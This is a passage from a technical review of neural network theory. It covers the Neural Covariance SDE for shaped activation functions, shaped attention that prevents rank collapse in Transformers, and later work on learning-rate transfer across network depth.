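To see how much this reduces the step, write $\varphi_s(x)$ as a multiple of $x$ plus $\frac{c_+-c_-}{2\sqrt n}|x|$. When two such functions of correlated Gaussian numbers $x$ and $y$ are multiplied, the mixed terms $x|y|$ and $|x|y$ average to zero by symmetry. The only remaining effect of the bend comes from $|x||y|$, with a coefficient of order $1/n$. After normalization, the average correlation at the next layer is $\rho+\nu(\rho)/n$ up to smaller terms and the effect of noise, with

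$$\nu(\rho)=\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi}\,\big(\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\theta=\arccos\rho$ is the angle between the two hidden vectors.

Averaging over $n$ neurons adds noise of order $1/\sqrt n$. These are the step sizes an SDE needs, and in the proportional limit Li and colleagues obtain the Neural Covariance SDE,

$$dV_t=b(V_t)\,dt+\Sigma(V_t)^{1/2}\,dB_t,$$

$$b^{\alpha\beta}=\nu(\rho^{\alpha\beta})\sqrt{V^{\alpha\alpha}V^{\beta\beta}},\qquad \Sigma^{\alpha\beta,\gamma\delta}=V^{\alpha\delta}V^{\beta\gamma}+V^{\alpha\gamma}V^{\beta\delta}.$$

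The equation starts from the scaled inner products of the inputs and runs until $t=T$. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the noise. Borenstein (2025), in *Infinite-Width SDE Limit for Covariance Dynamics*, derives $\Sigma$ from the rule that the mean of a product of four Gaussian numbers is a sum over the three ways to pair them. Subtracting the product of the two means removes one pairing and leaves the two terms in $\Sigma$.

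For a single input, $\nu(1)=0$ and the equation becomes $dV=\sqrt2\,V\,dB$. The squared length is still log-normal, but the variance of its logarithm is $2T$ instead of the $5T$ of an ordinary ReLU network. The variance is also $2T$ for a linear network, which the shaped network resembles layer by layer. With three or more inputs, the noise in one entry of $V$ depends on other entries, so the behavior of each pair does not determine the joint distribution of the outputs.

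### Why the noise cannot be dropped

The correlation between two inputs has an equation of its own:

$$d\rho_t=\big[\nu(\rho_t)+\mu(\rho_t)\big]dt+\sigma(\rho_t)\,dB_t,\qquad \mu(\rho)=-\tfrac12\rho(1-\rho^2),\quad \sigma(\rho)=1-\rho^2.$$

Only $\nu$ depends on the activation function. The other two terms come from multiplying random matrices and appear in linear networks too.

If $n=100$, $c_+=0$, $c_-=-1$ and $\rho=0.3$, then $\nu\approx0.091$, $\mu\approx-0.137$ and $\sigma=0.91$. One layer adds a drift of $(0.091-0.137)/100\approx-0.0005$ and a random step of typical size $0.91/\sqrt{100}\approx0.09$, about 200 times the size of the drift. The random steps partly cancel, but over 100 layers they can still move $\rho$ across much of the range from $-1$ to 1.

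The infinite-width calculation drops the noise and keeps only $\nu$, which takes $\rho$ from 0.3 to about 0.38 at $T=1$. If we kept $\mu$ as well, still without the noise, $\rho$ would fall to about 0.27. In simulations of networks with 150 layers of 150 neurons, Li and colleagues found a median correlation of about 0.55, and roughly one network in five ended above 0.9. Simulating the SDE closely reproduced the whole distribution.

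How can the median rise if the drift is negative? The equation for the angle $\theta$ helps here:

$$d\theta_t=\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi}\left(\theta_t\cot\theta_t-1\right)dt+\sin\theta_t\,dB_t .$$

The drift now comes only from the activation function, and it always reduces the angle. A linear network has no drift in $\theta$, but its noise is nearly proportional to $\theta$ when $\theta$ is small. A small angle therefore behaves like the squared length of one input, whose median falls as the noise compounds across layers while its mean stays the same. This is why an angle that becomes small tends to stay small.

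Shaping alone does not prevent collapse. Moving $c_-$ toward zero reduces $\nu$, but even a linear network's outputs for different inputs become highly correlated if $d/n$ is large enough. Li and colleagues suggest that practitioners simulate the SDE when they choose the shape, instead of relying on the infinite-width value. The simulation takes little compute because the number of steps depends on $T$ and not on the width. They used a step size of 0.01, which gives 100 steps for $T=1$. In their tests, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the network and the SDE shrank like $1/\sqrt n$.

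### Why the slopes must approach 1 like $1/\sqrt n$

With $1/n^p$ in place of $1/\sqrt n$ in the slopes, the activation function changes $\rho$ by about $\nu(\rho)/n^{2p}$ per layer. Over a number of layers proportional to $n$, these changes add up to order $n^{1-2p}$.

If $p<\frac12$, this total grows without bound and $\rho$ jumps to 1 at any positive $t$, as in an ordinary ReLU network, where $p=0$. If $p>\frac12$, the total vanishes and the correlation follows the equation for a linear network, which contains only $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Li and colleagues prove that only $p=\frac12$ gives a limit in which the activation function has an effect without forcing all correlations to 1. This assumes that $c_+$ and $c_-$ differ, since the function is linear if they are equal.

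The result fixes the rate of the scaling but not its constants. At $n=100$, a leaky ReLU with slope 0.9 fits the scaling with $c_-=-1$, and one with slope 0.5 fits it with $c_-=-5$. With slope 0.5, $\nu$ is 25 times as large, and the limit is probably a much rougher approximation at this width.

### Smooth functions and explosions

For a smooth function with $\varphi(0)=0$ and $\varphi'(0)=1$, Li and colleagues use

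$$\varphi_s(x)=s\,\varphi(x/s),\qquad s=a\sqrt n ,$$

with a constant $a>0$. As $s$ grows, the function acts on values closer to zero, where it is nearly straight. The factors of $s$ cancel between neighboring layers, so shaping every activation function is equivalent to dividing the network's input by $s$ and multiplying its output by $s$.

The squared length now has a drift:

$$dV_t=\frac{k}{a^2}V_t(V_t-1)\,dt+\sqrt2\,V_t\,dB_t,\qquad k=\tfrac34\varphi''(0)^2+\varphi'''(0).$$

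If $k$ is negative, the drift pulls $V$ back toward 1. If $k$ is positive, it pushes $V$ away from 1, and above 1 the push grows like $V^2$. Growth of this kind can reach infinity in finite time. For example, the solution of $dX/dt=X^2$ with $X_0=1$ is $1/(1-t)$, which is infinite at $t=1$. Li and colleagues prove that $V$ explodes in finite time with positive probability if $k>0$, and never does if $k\le0$. For a network, finite time means a finite ratio of depth to width.

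The test depends only on the second and third derivatives of $\varphi$ at zero. For $\tanh$, $\varphi''(0)=0$ and $\varphi'''(0)=-2$, so $k=-2$ and the network is stable. The logistic sigmoid, shifted and rescaled to pass through zero with slope 1, has $k=-\frac12$ and is also stable.

Softplus, $\log(1+e^{x+x_0})$, depends on the shift $x_0$. After the same normalization, $\varphi''(0)=1/(1+e^{x_0})$ and $\varphi'''(0)=(1-e^{x_0})/(1+e^{x_0})^2$. Therefore

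$$k=\frac{\frac34+1-e^{x_0}}{(1+e^{x_0})^2}=\frac{\frac74-e^{x_0}}{(1+e^{x_0})^2},$$

and the network is stable when $x_0\ge\log\frac74\approx0.56$. Both the preprint and the published NeurIPS version print $\frac54$ in place of $\frac74$ and give the threshold as $\log\frac54\approx0.097$, which is an arithmetic slip (0.097 is also the base-10 logarithm of $\frac54$, not the natural one).

The correction changes the classification of one example, a shift of about 0.41 that Martens and colleagues had arrived at numerically. Li and colleagues count it as stable, but with the corrected threshold it is slightly unstable, with $k\approx0.04$. The effect should be weak, because without noise and with $a=1$, $V$ would have to start at about 26 to explode within $T=1$. The correction doesn't change the results Li and colleagues got from simulating networks with 100 layers of 100 neurons, where they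 saw explosions at $x_0=0$, with $k\approx0.19$, and stable behavior at $x_0=\log2\approx0.69$.

### The connection to residual networks

When $(c_+-c_-)^2=1$, the drift $\nu$ gives the same equation, $d\rho/dt=\nu(\rho)$, that Hayou and Yang found for residual networks with a $1/\sqrt d$ residual weight. Li and Nica attribute the match to the form of a shaped layer, which multiplies the signal plus a small nonlinear correction by a random matrix. If the network is much wider than it is deep, these matrices nearly preserve lengths and angles, and replacing them by the identity leaves the limiting covariance unchanged. After this replacement, each layer outputs the signal plus a small correction, as a residual layer does.

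They prove this for depths that grow more slowly than the width, $d=n^{2p}$ with $p$ between 0 and $\frac12$, and slopes that differ from 1 by order $1/\sqrt d$. The noise then disappears, and the covariance follows an ordinary differential equation. Li and Nica warn that two networks with the same covariance at initialization will probably train differently.

### Many inputs and Bayesian inference

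The 2022 paper left open what happens when one conditions these random networks on data. In Bayesian inference, the distribution of networks at initialization serves as a prior, and the posterior gives more weight to networks that fit the training examples. Li and colleagues could describe the prior with their SDE but had no direct way to calculate the posterior or sample from it.

Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, take up this question. With squared error and a Gaussian output layer, the posterior depends on the prior only through averages of $\exp(-\frac12v^\top Vv)$, where $V$ is the last covariance matrix, now including the test input, and $v$ is a vector with one entry per input. The SDE determines these averages. Hanin and Jiang prove that the corresponding quantities in finite networks converge to the ones calculated from the SDE for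 any fixed number $m$ of training examples. They then let $m$ grow, and the quantity that acts as an effective depth is

$$\frac{d\,m}{n}.$$

The equations are hard to solve in general, so most of the explicit results are expansions for small $dm/n$. To first order, the posterior predictions match those of a kernel method whose kernel depends on the training data. Hanin and Jiang also derive a criterion for when depth helps, meaning that a larger $dm/n$ makes the observed data more probable under the model. The analysis requires fewer training examples than input dimensions.

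The number of inputs also matters in a linear network before training. Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, study the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ of $V$. A very small eigenvalue means that some combination of the inputs has almost disappeared from the hidden layer. In the proportional limit with $m$ fixed, the eigenvalues satisfy

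$$d\lambda_i=\sqrt2\,\lambda_i\,dB_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\,dt .$$

Each eigenvalue follows the geometric Brownian motion of a single input, plus a force that pushes nearby eigenvalues apart. This force dominates when there are many inputs. If the number of inputs $m$ then goes to infinity with $dm/n$ tending to a constant, the histogram of eigenvalues approaches a fixed curve. When all the eigenvalues start at 1, this curve is called the free log-normal distribution.

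For example, suppose a linear network with five layers of 10,000 neurons receives 200 perpendicular inputs, scaled so that every eigenvalue starts at 1. The ratio $d/n$ is 0.0005, so the infinite-width limit is an excellent approximation for any one input. But $dm/n=0.1$, and the formula for the limiting distribution puts the eigenvalues between about 0.50 and 1.80. At $dm/n=1$ the range is about 0.08 to 4.9. A network can therefore be wide enough for each input separately and still distort a large dataset considerably. The theorem takes the limits one after the other, with $m$ last, so it does not directly cover $d$, $n$ and $m$ growing together.

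Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, relate the correlation between inputs to learning at infinite width. They study unshaped networks with activation functions such as $\tanh$ or the sine, at the one choice of weight and bias variances where correlations can survive to any depth in a controlled way. With this choice, the signal shrinks slowly with depth, into the range where the activation function is nearly linear. At infinite depth, the neural tangent kernel becomes exactly proportional to the matrix of output correlations. Correlations at initialization therefore determine how quickly the network learns different patterns in the data.

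This result takes the width to infinity before the depth, so the kernel stays fixed during training. For finite networks, Combette and colleagues find that replacing Gaussian weight matrices with random orthogonal ones removes the leading fluctuations, which are of order $d/n$. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so multiplying by one doesn't add the noise that drives the Neural Covariance SDE.

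## The Shaped Transformer: attention that keeps tokens distinct

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, read a text as a sequence of $m$ tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has a vector of $n$ numbers, and attention layers mix these vectors. In *The Shaped Transformer*, Noci and colleagues use the covariance matrix $V$ to compare the tokens of one sequence, rather than separate inputs, as in the 2022 paper.

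Their attention layer takes a matrix $X_\ell$ with one row per token and computes

$$X_{\ell+1}=\lambda X_\ell+\gamma A_\ell X_\ell\frac{W^V_\ell}{\sqrt n},\qquad A_\ell=\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{Y_\ell}{\tau}\right),\qquad Y_\ell=\frac1n X_\ell W^Q_\ell (W^K_\ell)^\top X_\ell^\top .$$

The matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$, of size $n\times n_k$, turn each token into a query and a key. The score $Y^{\alpha\beta}$ is the inner product of token $\alpha$'s query with token $\beta$'s key. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum, so the entries in a row of $A$ are positive and add up to 1. Each token receives a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by the value matrix $W^V$. A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the weights more equal. The usual choice is $\tau=\sqrt{n_k}$.

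### How attention makes tokens alike

Repeated averaging makes tokens more similar. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that in a network of attention layers alone this happens extremely fast. Let $R$ measure how far the tokens are from being identical. After $d$ layers, the distance is at most

$$C^{(3^d-1)/2}\,R^{3^d},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the weights. With $C=1$ and $R=0.5$, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than $10^{-8}$ after three. The cube arises because the differences between scores are of order $R^2$, and attention applies them to tokens that themselves differ by $R$. This is rank collapse: every row of $X$ approaches the same vector, so the matrix approaches rank 1. The bound guarantees collapse only for small enough weights and differences, but Dong and colleagues observed it well outside that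 range.

Rank collapse also stops attention from learning. If all the tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the attention weights has no effect on the output. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) proved in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that the gradients with respect to the queries and keys are then zero, assuming attention is uniform at initialization.

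Dong and colleagues had found that skip connections prevent the collapse because they carry a copy of each token past the averaging. The 2022 paper showed that this protection weakens with depth. Its formulas assume uniform attention and linear feedforward layers. For 128 perpendicular tokens of equal length, with $\lambda=\gamma=1$, they give a correlation between tokens of about 0.33 after six blocks and 0.97 after twelve. With $\gamma=1/\sqrt d$, the correlation stays near 0.01 at any depth.

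*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) recounts a proof by Wu and colleagues that attention with layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and variance, can settle at any rank from 1 up to full rank. This disproved Dong and colleagues' additional conclusion that layer normalization plays no role.

A collapsed network may not recover by itself. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes Transformers with 12 and 24 layers that collapsed during training when their skip connections were weak. None of the eight collapsed networks in the main study recovered in 4,000 further steps, and their attention stayed close to uniform. Adding a penalty for collapse to the training loss did not help, and only strengthening the skip connections again restored the rank.

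### Three changes to attention

To get a stochastic differential equation in the proportional limit, each layer must change $V$ by a drift of order $1/n$ and noise of order $1/\sqrt n$. Ordinary attention changes it much more. For a large temperature, the weight that token $\alpha$ gives to token $\beta$ is

$$A^{\alpha\beta}=\frac1m+\frac{1}{\tau m}\left(Y^{\alpha\beta}-\overline{Y^\alpha}\right)+O(\tau^{-2}),$$

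where $\overline{Y^\alpha}$ is the average score in the row. The leading term, $1/m$, averages all the tokens equally, and it does not contain $\tau$. Raising the temperature only removes the differences around this average. A very low temperature could in principle make each token attend only to itself, but Softmax would then saturate, which makes training unstable.

Noci and colleagues therefore replace the attention matrix by

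$$A=I+\mathrm{Softmax}(Y/\tau)-\frac1m\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,\qquad \tau=\tau_0\sqrt{n\,n_k}.$$

They subtract the uniform average, add the identity matrix $I$ so that each token mostly keeps its own content, and raise the temperature by a factor of $\tau_0\sqrt n$. They call the result shaped attention. In a language model where each token can attend only to earlier ones, the average subtracted in each row covers only the visible tokens.

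The size of the scores determines the temperature $\tau$. For tokens with squared length $V^{\alpha\alpha}=1$, a score has standard deviation $\sqrt{n_k}$, so dividing by $\tau$ makes it of order $1/\sqrt n$. The scaled scores affect the average of $V$ through squares of such terms, so their effect is of order $1/n$, as required. The same balance sets the slopes of a shaped ReLU.

For a width of 768 and eight heads (attention matrices computed side by side) of 96 dimensions each, setting $\tau_0=1$ gives $\tau=\sqrt{768\cdot96}\approx272$, compared with the usual $\sqrt{96}\approx9.8$. With 128 tokens, a typical off-diagonal entry of $A$ is then about 0.0003 at initialization.

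Noci and colleagues tested whether all three changes are necessary by removing them one or two at a time in simulations with 150 layers of width 300. $V$ degenerated at large depth in every case. With $\gamma^2=\tfrac12$, as in this test, we can see why for two of the changes. If we keep the high temperature but leave out the subtraction, the identity and the uniform average add up, and the squared length of the average token grows by a factor of about 2.5 per layer. If we leave out the identity, $A$ is almost zero and each layer roughly halves the squared lengths.

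Another simulation compared shaped attention with Pre-LN, the standard design that applies layer normalization before each attention and feedforward layer. Tokens that started with a correlation of 0.2 became nearly parallel over 150 layers in unshaped networks, and Pre-LN helped only a little. Shaped attention kept the tokens distinct, and the gradients of its value and query matrices stayed stable with depth.

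### The equations for residual layers and attention

A Transformer alternates attention with feedforward layers, which act on each token separately. Here a feedforward layer multiplies by a random matrix, applies a shaped ReLU and multiplies by a second random matrix, and a skip connection adds the old signal. With $\lambda^2+\gamma^2=1$ and both weights fixed as the network grows, its covariance equation has drift and noise

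$$b_{\text{res}}^{\alpha\beta}=\gamma^2\nu(\rho^{\alpha\beta})\sqrt{V^{\alpha\alpha}V^{\beta\beta}},\qquad \Sigma_{\text{res}}=2\gamma^2\,\Sigma_{\text{lin}},$$

where $\nu$ is the drift function of the Neural Covariance SDE and $\Sigma_{\text{lin}}$ is its noise matrix. The 2 is there because each layer has two random matrices.

The factor $\gamma^2$ multiplies both terms, so reducing it has the same effect as making the network shallower. A network with 100 layers and $\gamma^2=0.1$ has approximately the same distribution of $V$ as one with 10 layers and $\gamma=1$. The relationship is simpler than for the unshaped ResNets of the 2021 paper, because shaping removes the covariance between layers in the limit.

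For shaped attention, the equation is

$$dV_t=b(V_t)\,dt+\Sigma(V_t)^{1/2}dB_t,\qquad \Sigma=\gamma^2(2-\gamma^2)\,\Sigma_{\text{lin}}+\frac{\gamma^4}{\tau_0^2}\,\mathcal A,$$

$$b^{\alpha\beta}=\frac{\gamma^2}{\tau_0^2}\left(P^{\alpha\beta}+Q^{\alpha\beta}+Q^{\beta\alpha}\right),$$

$$P^{\alpha\beta}=\frac1{m^2}\sum_{\nu,\kappa}S_1^{\alpha\nu,\beta\kappa}\,V^{\nu\kappa},\qquad Q^{\alpha\beta}=\frac1{2m}\sum_\nu S_2^{\alpha\nu}\,V^{\nu\beta}.$$

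Here $\nu$ and $\kappa$ index the tokens. The quantity $S_1^{\alpha\nu,\beta\kappa}$ is $V^{\alpha\beta}$ times the covariance of tokens $\nu$ and $\kappa$ after subtracting the average token from both. $S_2^{\alpha\nu}$ is $V^{\alpha\alpha}$ times the amount by which token $\nu$'s squared distance from the average token exceeds the typical one. Both are zero if all the tokens are identical.

The matrix $\mathcal A$, also built from $S_1$, describes the extra noise from the random scores. A shaped ReLU adds no such noise. In the full shaped Transformer, the drifts of the two kinds of layers add up, and so do their noise matrices.

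The first part of $\Sigma$ is the noise of a linear network, and no change to the attention matrix removes it. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that rank collapse with depth persists even when the attention matrix is the identity, because the network still multiplies the value matrices together. Shaped attention can therefore keep tokens distinct at any depth only if the width grows too, or if $\gamma$ is small enough.

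### When the equation can blow up

The drift $b$ is cubic in the entries of $V$, so it could push $V$ to infinity in finite time. Noci and colleagues therefore prove convergence only up to a stopping time, the first time the size of $V$ exceeds some bound $r$. The result holds for every $r$, but it does not guarantee that $V$ stays finite up to the last layer.

An example suggests that the danger is small for ordinary inputs. For $m$ perpendicular tokens with the same squared length $v$, the drift of $v$ reduces to

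$$\frac{\gamma^2(m-1)}{\tau_0^2m^2}\,v^3 .$$

With 128 tokens, $\gamma^2=\tfrac12$, $\tau_0=1$ and the noise ignored, a squared length that starts at $v=1$ becomes infinite at $t\approx129$, when the network is about 129 times as deep as it is wide. If it starts at $v=100$, it becomes infinite at $t\approx0.013$.

Noci and colleagues had to use oversized inputs of this kind to produce instability reliably. They simulated networks with 200 layers of width 200, gave the initial tokens about ten times their normal length, and stopped each simulation when an eigenvalue of $V$ left the range from $10^{-4}$ to $10^4$. This took longer with smaller values of $\gamma$.

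### Training on language

They also ran training experiments, which they call preliminary. The task was masked language modeling, in which 15% of the tokens are hidden and the network predicts them. The networks had a width of 768 and 18 or 24 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer. Training ran for 100,000 steps on parts of English Wikipedia and a collection of books, with four random seeds for each setting. The shaped networks had no layer normalization, and the baseline was a Pre-LN Transformer.

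Shaping that stayed fixed during training made learning much slower, so Noci and colleagues tried two adjustments. "Recover" gradually removes the shaping over the first 4,000 steps, leaving ordinary attention and ReLU. "Learn" keeps the shaping and trains its coefficients along with the weights. The table gives test losses, where lower is better, and scores after further training on three tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. CoLA tests whether sentences are grammatical, MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases, and RTE whether one sentence implies another.

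| Blocks | Model | Test loss | CoLA | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Pre-LN | 2.07 | 0.139 | 0.797 | 0.504 |
| 18 | Learn, $\gamma=0.2$ | 2.06 | 0.182 | 0.813 | 0.528 |
| 18 | Recover, $\gamma=0.2$ | 2.03 | 0.221 | 0.809 | 0.520 |
| 24 | Pre-LN | 2.01 | 0.022 | 0.785 | 0.480 |
| 24 | Learn, $\gamma=0.05$ | 2.03 | 0.150 | 0.812 | 0.513 |
| 24 | Recover, $\gamma=0.05$ | 2.00 | 0.211 | 0.803 | 0.529 |

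The values of $\gamma$ are the initial ones, since training changed them too. With 24 blocks, the difference in test loss between Recover and the baseline is no larger than the variation between seeds. The shaped networks did better on all three GLUE tasks, most clearly on CoLA, but the RTE scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

At a learning rate of 0.001, attention in the baseline concentrated on single tokens, a known sign of unstable training. This did not happen with Recover, even after the shaping was gone. So the network's state at initialization seems to have had a lasting effect.

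But training diverged when $\gamma$ started above 0.2. The networks were also far from the theory's regime, with $d/n=24/768\approx0.03$. At $\gamma=0.2$, the covariance equation gives a standard deviation of only about 0.1 for the logarithm of the squared length. The experiments show that a Transformer can train without layer normalization if it is shaped at initialization, but they hardly test what happens when depth is comparable to width.

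### Later uses of shaped attention

The main follow-up, *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (He and Hofmann, 2023), shares two authors with the original paper and uses shaped attention to remove the skip connection around the attention layer. It keeps the identity and the subtraction, with trainable coefficients, but initializes the query matrix to zero instead of raising the temperature, so the attention matrix is exactly the identity before training.

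This alone trained more slowly than a standard Transformer. He and Hofmann recovered the speed by limiting how much training could change the value matrix and the projection matrix that combines the heads. Fixing both to the identity, which removes them from nearly every layer, worked about as well. Good behavior at initialization was therefore not enough, and He and Hofmann write that they would not have found the design from theory alone.

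Their simplified networks made as much progress per training step as Pre-LN Transformers at depths of up to 72 blocks. In a test with BERT, a model for masked language modeling, they used 16% fewer parameters, ran 9% to 16% faster and scored about 78.4 on GLUE, compared with 78.9 for the baseline, a difference within the noise. These versions kept layer normalization, and fine-tuning without it sometimes produced invalid numbers.

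He and Hofmann describe their models, with 100 to 300 million parameters, as small compared with the largest Transformers. No larger test of shaped attention seems to have followed, and mainstream language models do not appear to use it. In theoretical work, *Attention-based clustering* (2025) uses it to remove a bias in attention heads that estimate the centers of clusters.

### Learning rates that carry over to deeper networks

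The paper's prediction about tuning has had more influence. The best learning rate usually changes with the size of the network, and searching for it on a large network takes a lot of compute. Greg Yang and Edward Hu developed the maximal update parameterization (μP), which scales the weights and learning rates with width so that features change at the same speed in wide and narrow networks. One can then tune a narrow network and use the same settings for a wide one. Noci and colleagues expected that a joint limit of depth and width would also let one reuse settings across depths.

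Later in 2023, Bordelon, Noci, Li, Hanin and colleagues did this with μP and a residual weight of $1/\sqrt d$ in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*. In convolutional ResNets trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate stayed about the same across widths and depths, whereas under μP alone it changed with depth. Vision Transformers, which apply attention to images, gave similar results. Bordelon and colleagues also derived equations for training in the limit, where the features keep changing. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) finds the same transfer across depth in linear residual networks with this scaling.

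The prediction came true, but in a different limit. *The Shaped Transformer* keeps the residual weight $\gamma$ fixed. If the weight is $1/\sqrt d$ instead, the ratio $d/n$ no longer matters, as in Hayou and Yang's theory.

Greg Yang, Dingli Yu, Chen Zhu and Soufiane Hayou proposed the same $1/\sqrt d$ scaling, known as depth-μP, in *Tensor Programs VI* (2023), but argued that exact transfer across depth was impossible for layers with several weight matrices. Dey, Zhang and colleagues, again including Noci, Li and Hanin, disagreed in *Don't be lazy* (2025). Their method, CompleteP, uses a residual weight proportional to $1/d$, with matching rules for the optimizer.

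They explain this by comparing two parts of a training step. Suppose a residual layer multiplies by two weight matrices in turn and has residual weight $d^{-a}$. For all $d$ layers together to change the features by order 1, each weight must change by order $d^{a-1}$. The part of the layer's change that is linear in these updates then has order $d^{-a}\cdot d^{a-1}=1/d$. The part containing the product of both updates has order $d^{-a}\cdot d^{2(a-1)}=d^{a-2}$, which is smaller by a factor of $d^{1-a}$.

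With $a=\tfrac12$, this factor is $\sqrt d$, so each layer trains more like its linear approximation as the network gets deeper. With $a=1$, the balance between the two parts is the same at every depth. Dey and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their results rather than a proof that learning rates must transfer.

In their tests on language models with 2 to 128 layers, only $a=1$ kept the best learning rate stable. At about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, a network with 32 layers of width 1,984 needed 11.8% less computation with CompleteP than with μP to reach the same loss. For 179 layers of width 832, the reduction was 34.4%. Setting $a=\tfrac12$ did worse than μP for both shapes. The deeper network has $d/n\approx0.22$, seven times the ratio in the shaped Transformer experiments, but the 32-layer network reached a lower loss.

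Work from 2026 suggests that the need for a depth correction depends on the optimizer and the architecture:

- *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) finds that depth-μP keeps the best learning rate between 0.014 and 0.016 as depth goes from 8 to 24, with width growing in proportion. Without it, the best rate falls from 0.016 to 0.008. The lowest losses are comparable either way, so the benefit here is easier tuning.
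- *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) reports a similar shift for the optimizer Scion when its depth-dependent learning-rate scaling is left out.
- In *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026), GPT-2 models over a 64-fold range of depths have nearly the same best learning rate with the optimizers Muon and MOGA. With Adam, the best rate falls by a factor of 2.
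- Normalized Transformers, which keep their vectors at a fixed length, already transfer fairly well across depth without a correction, according to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), though the deepest ones become somewhat unstable. During training, the weights on their new signals shrink on average roughly like $1/\sqrt d$.

These rules cover changes in network size. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out that μP does not directly cover larger training sets, even though larger models are usually trained on more data.
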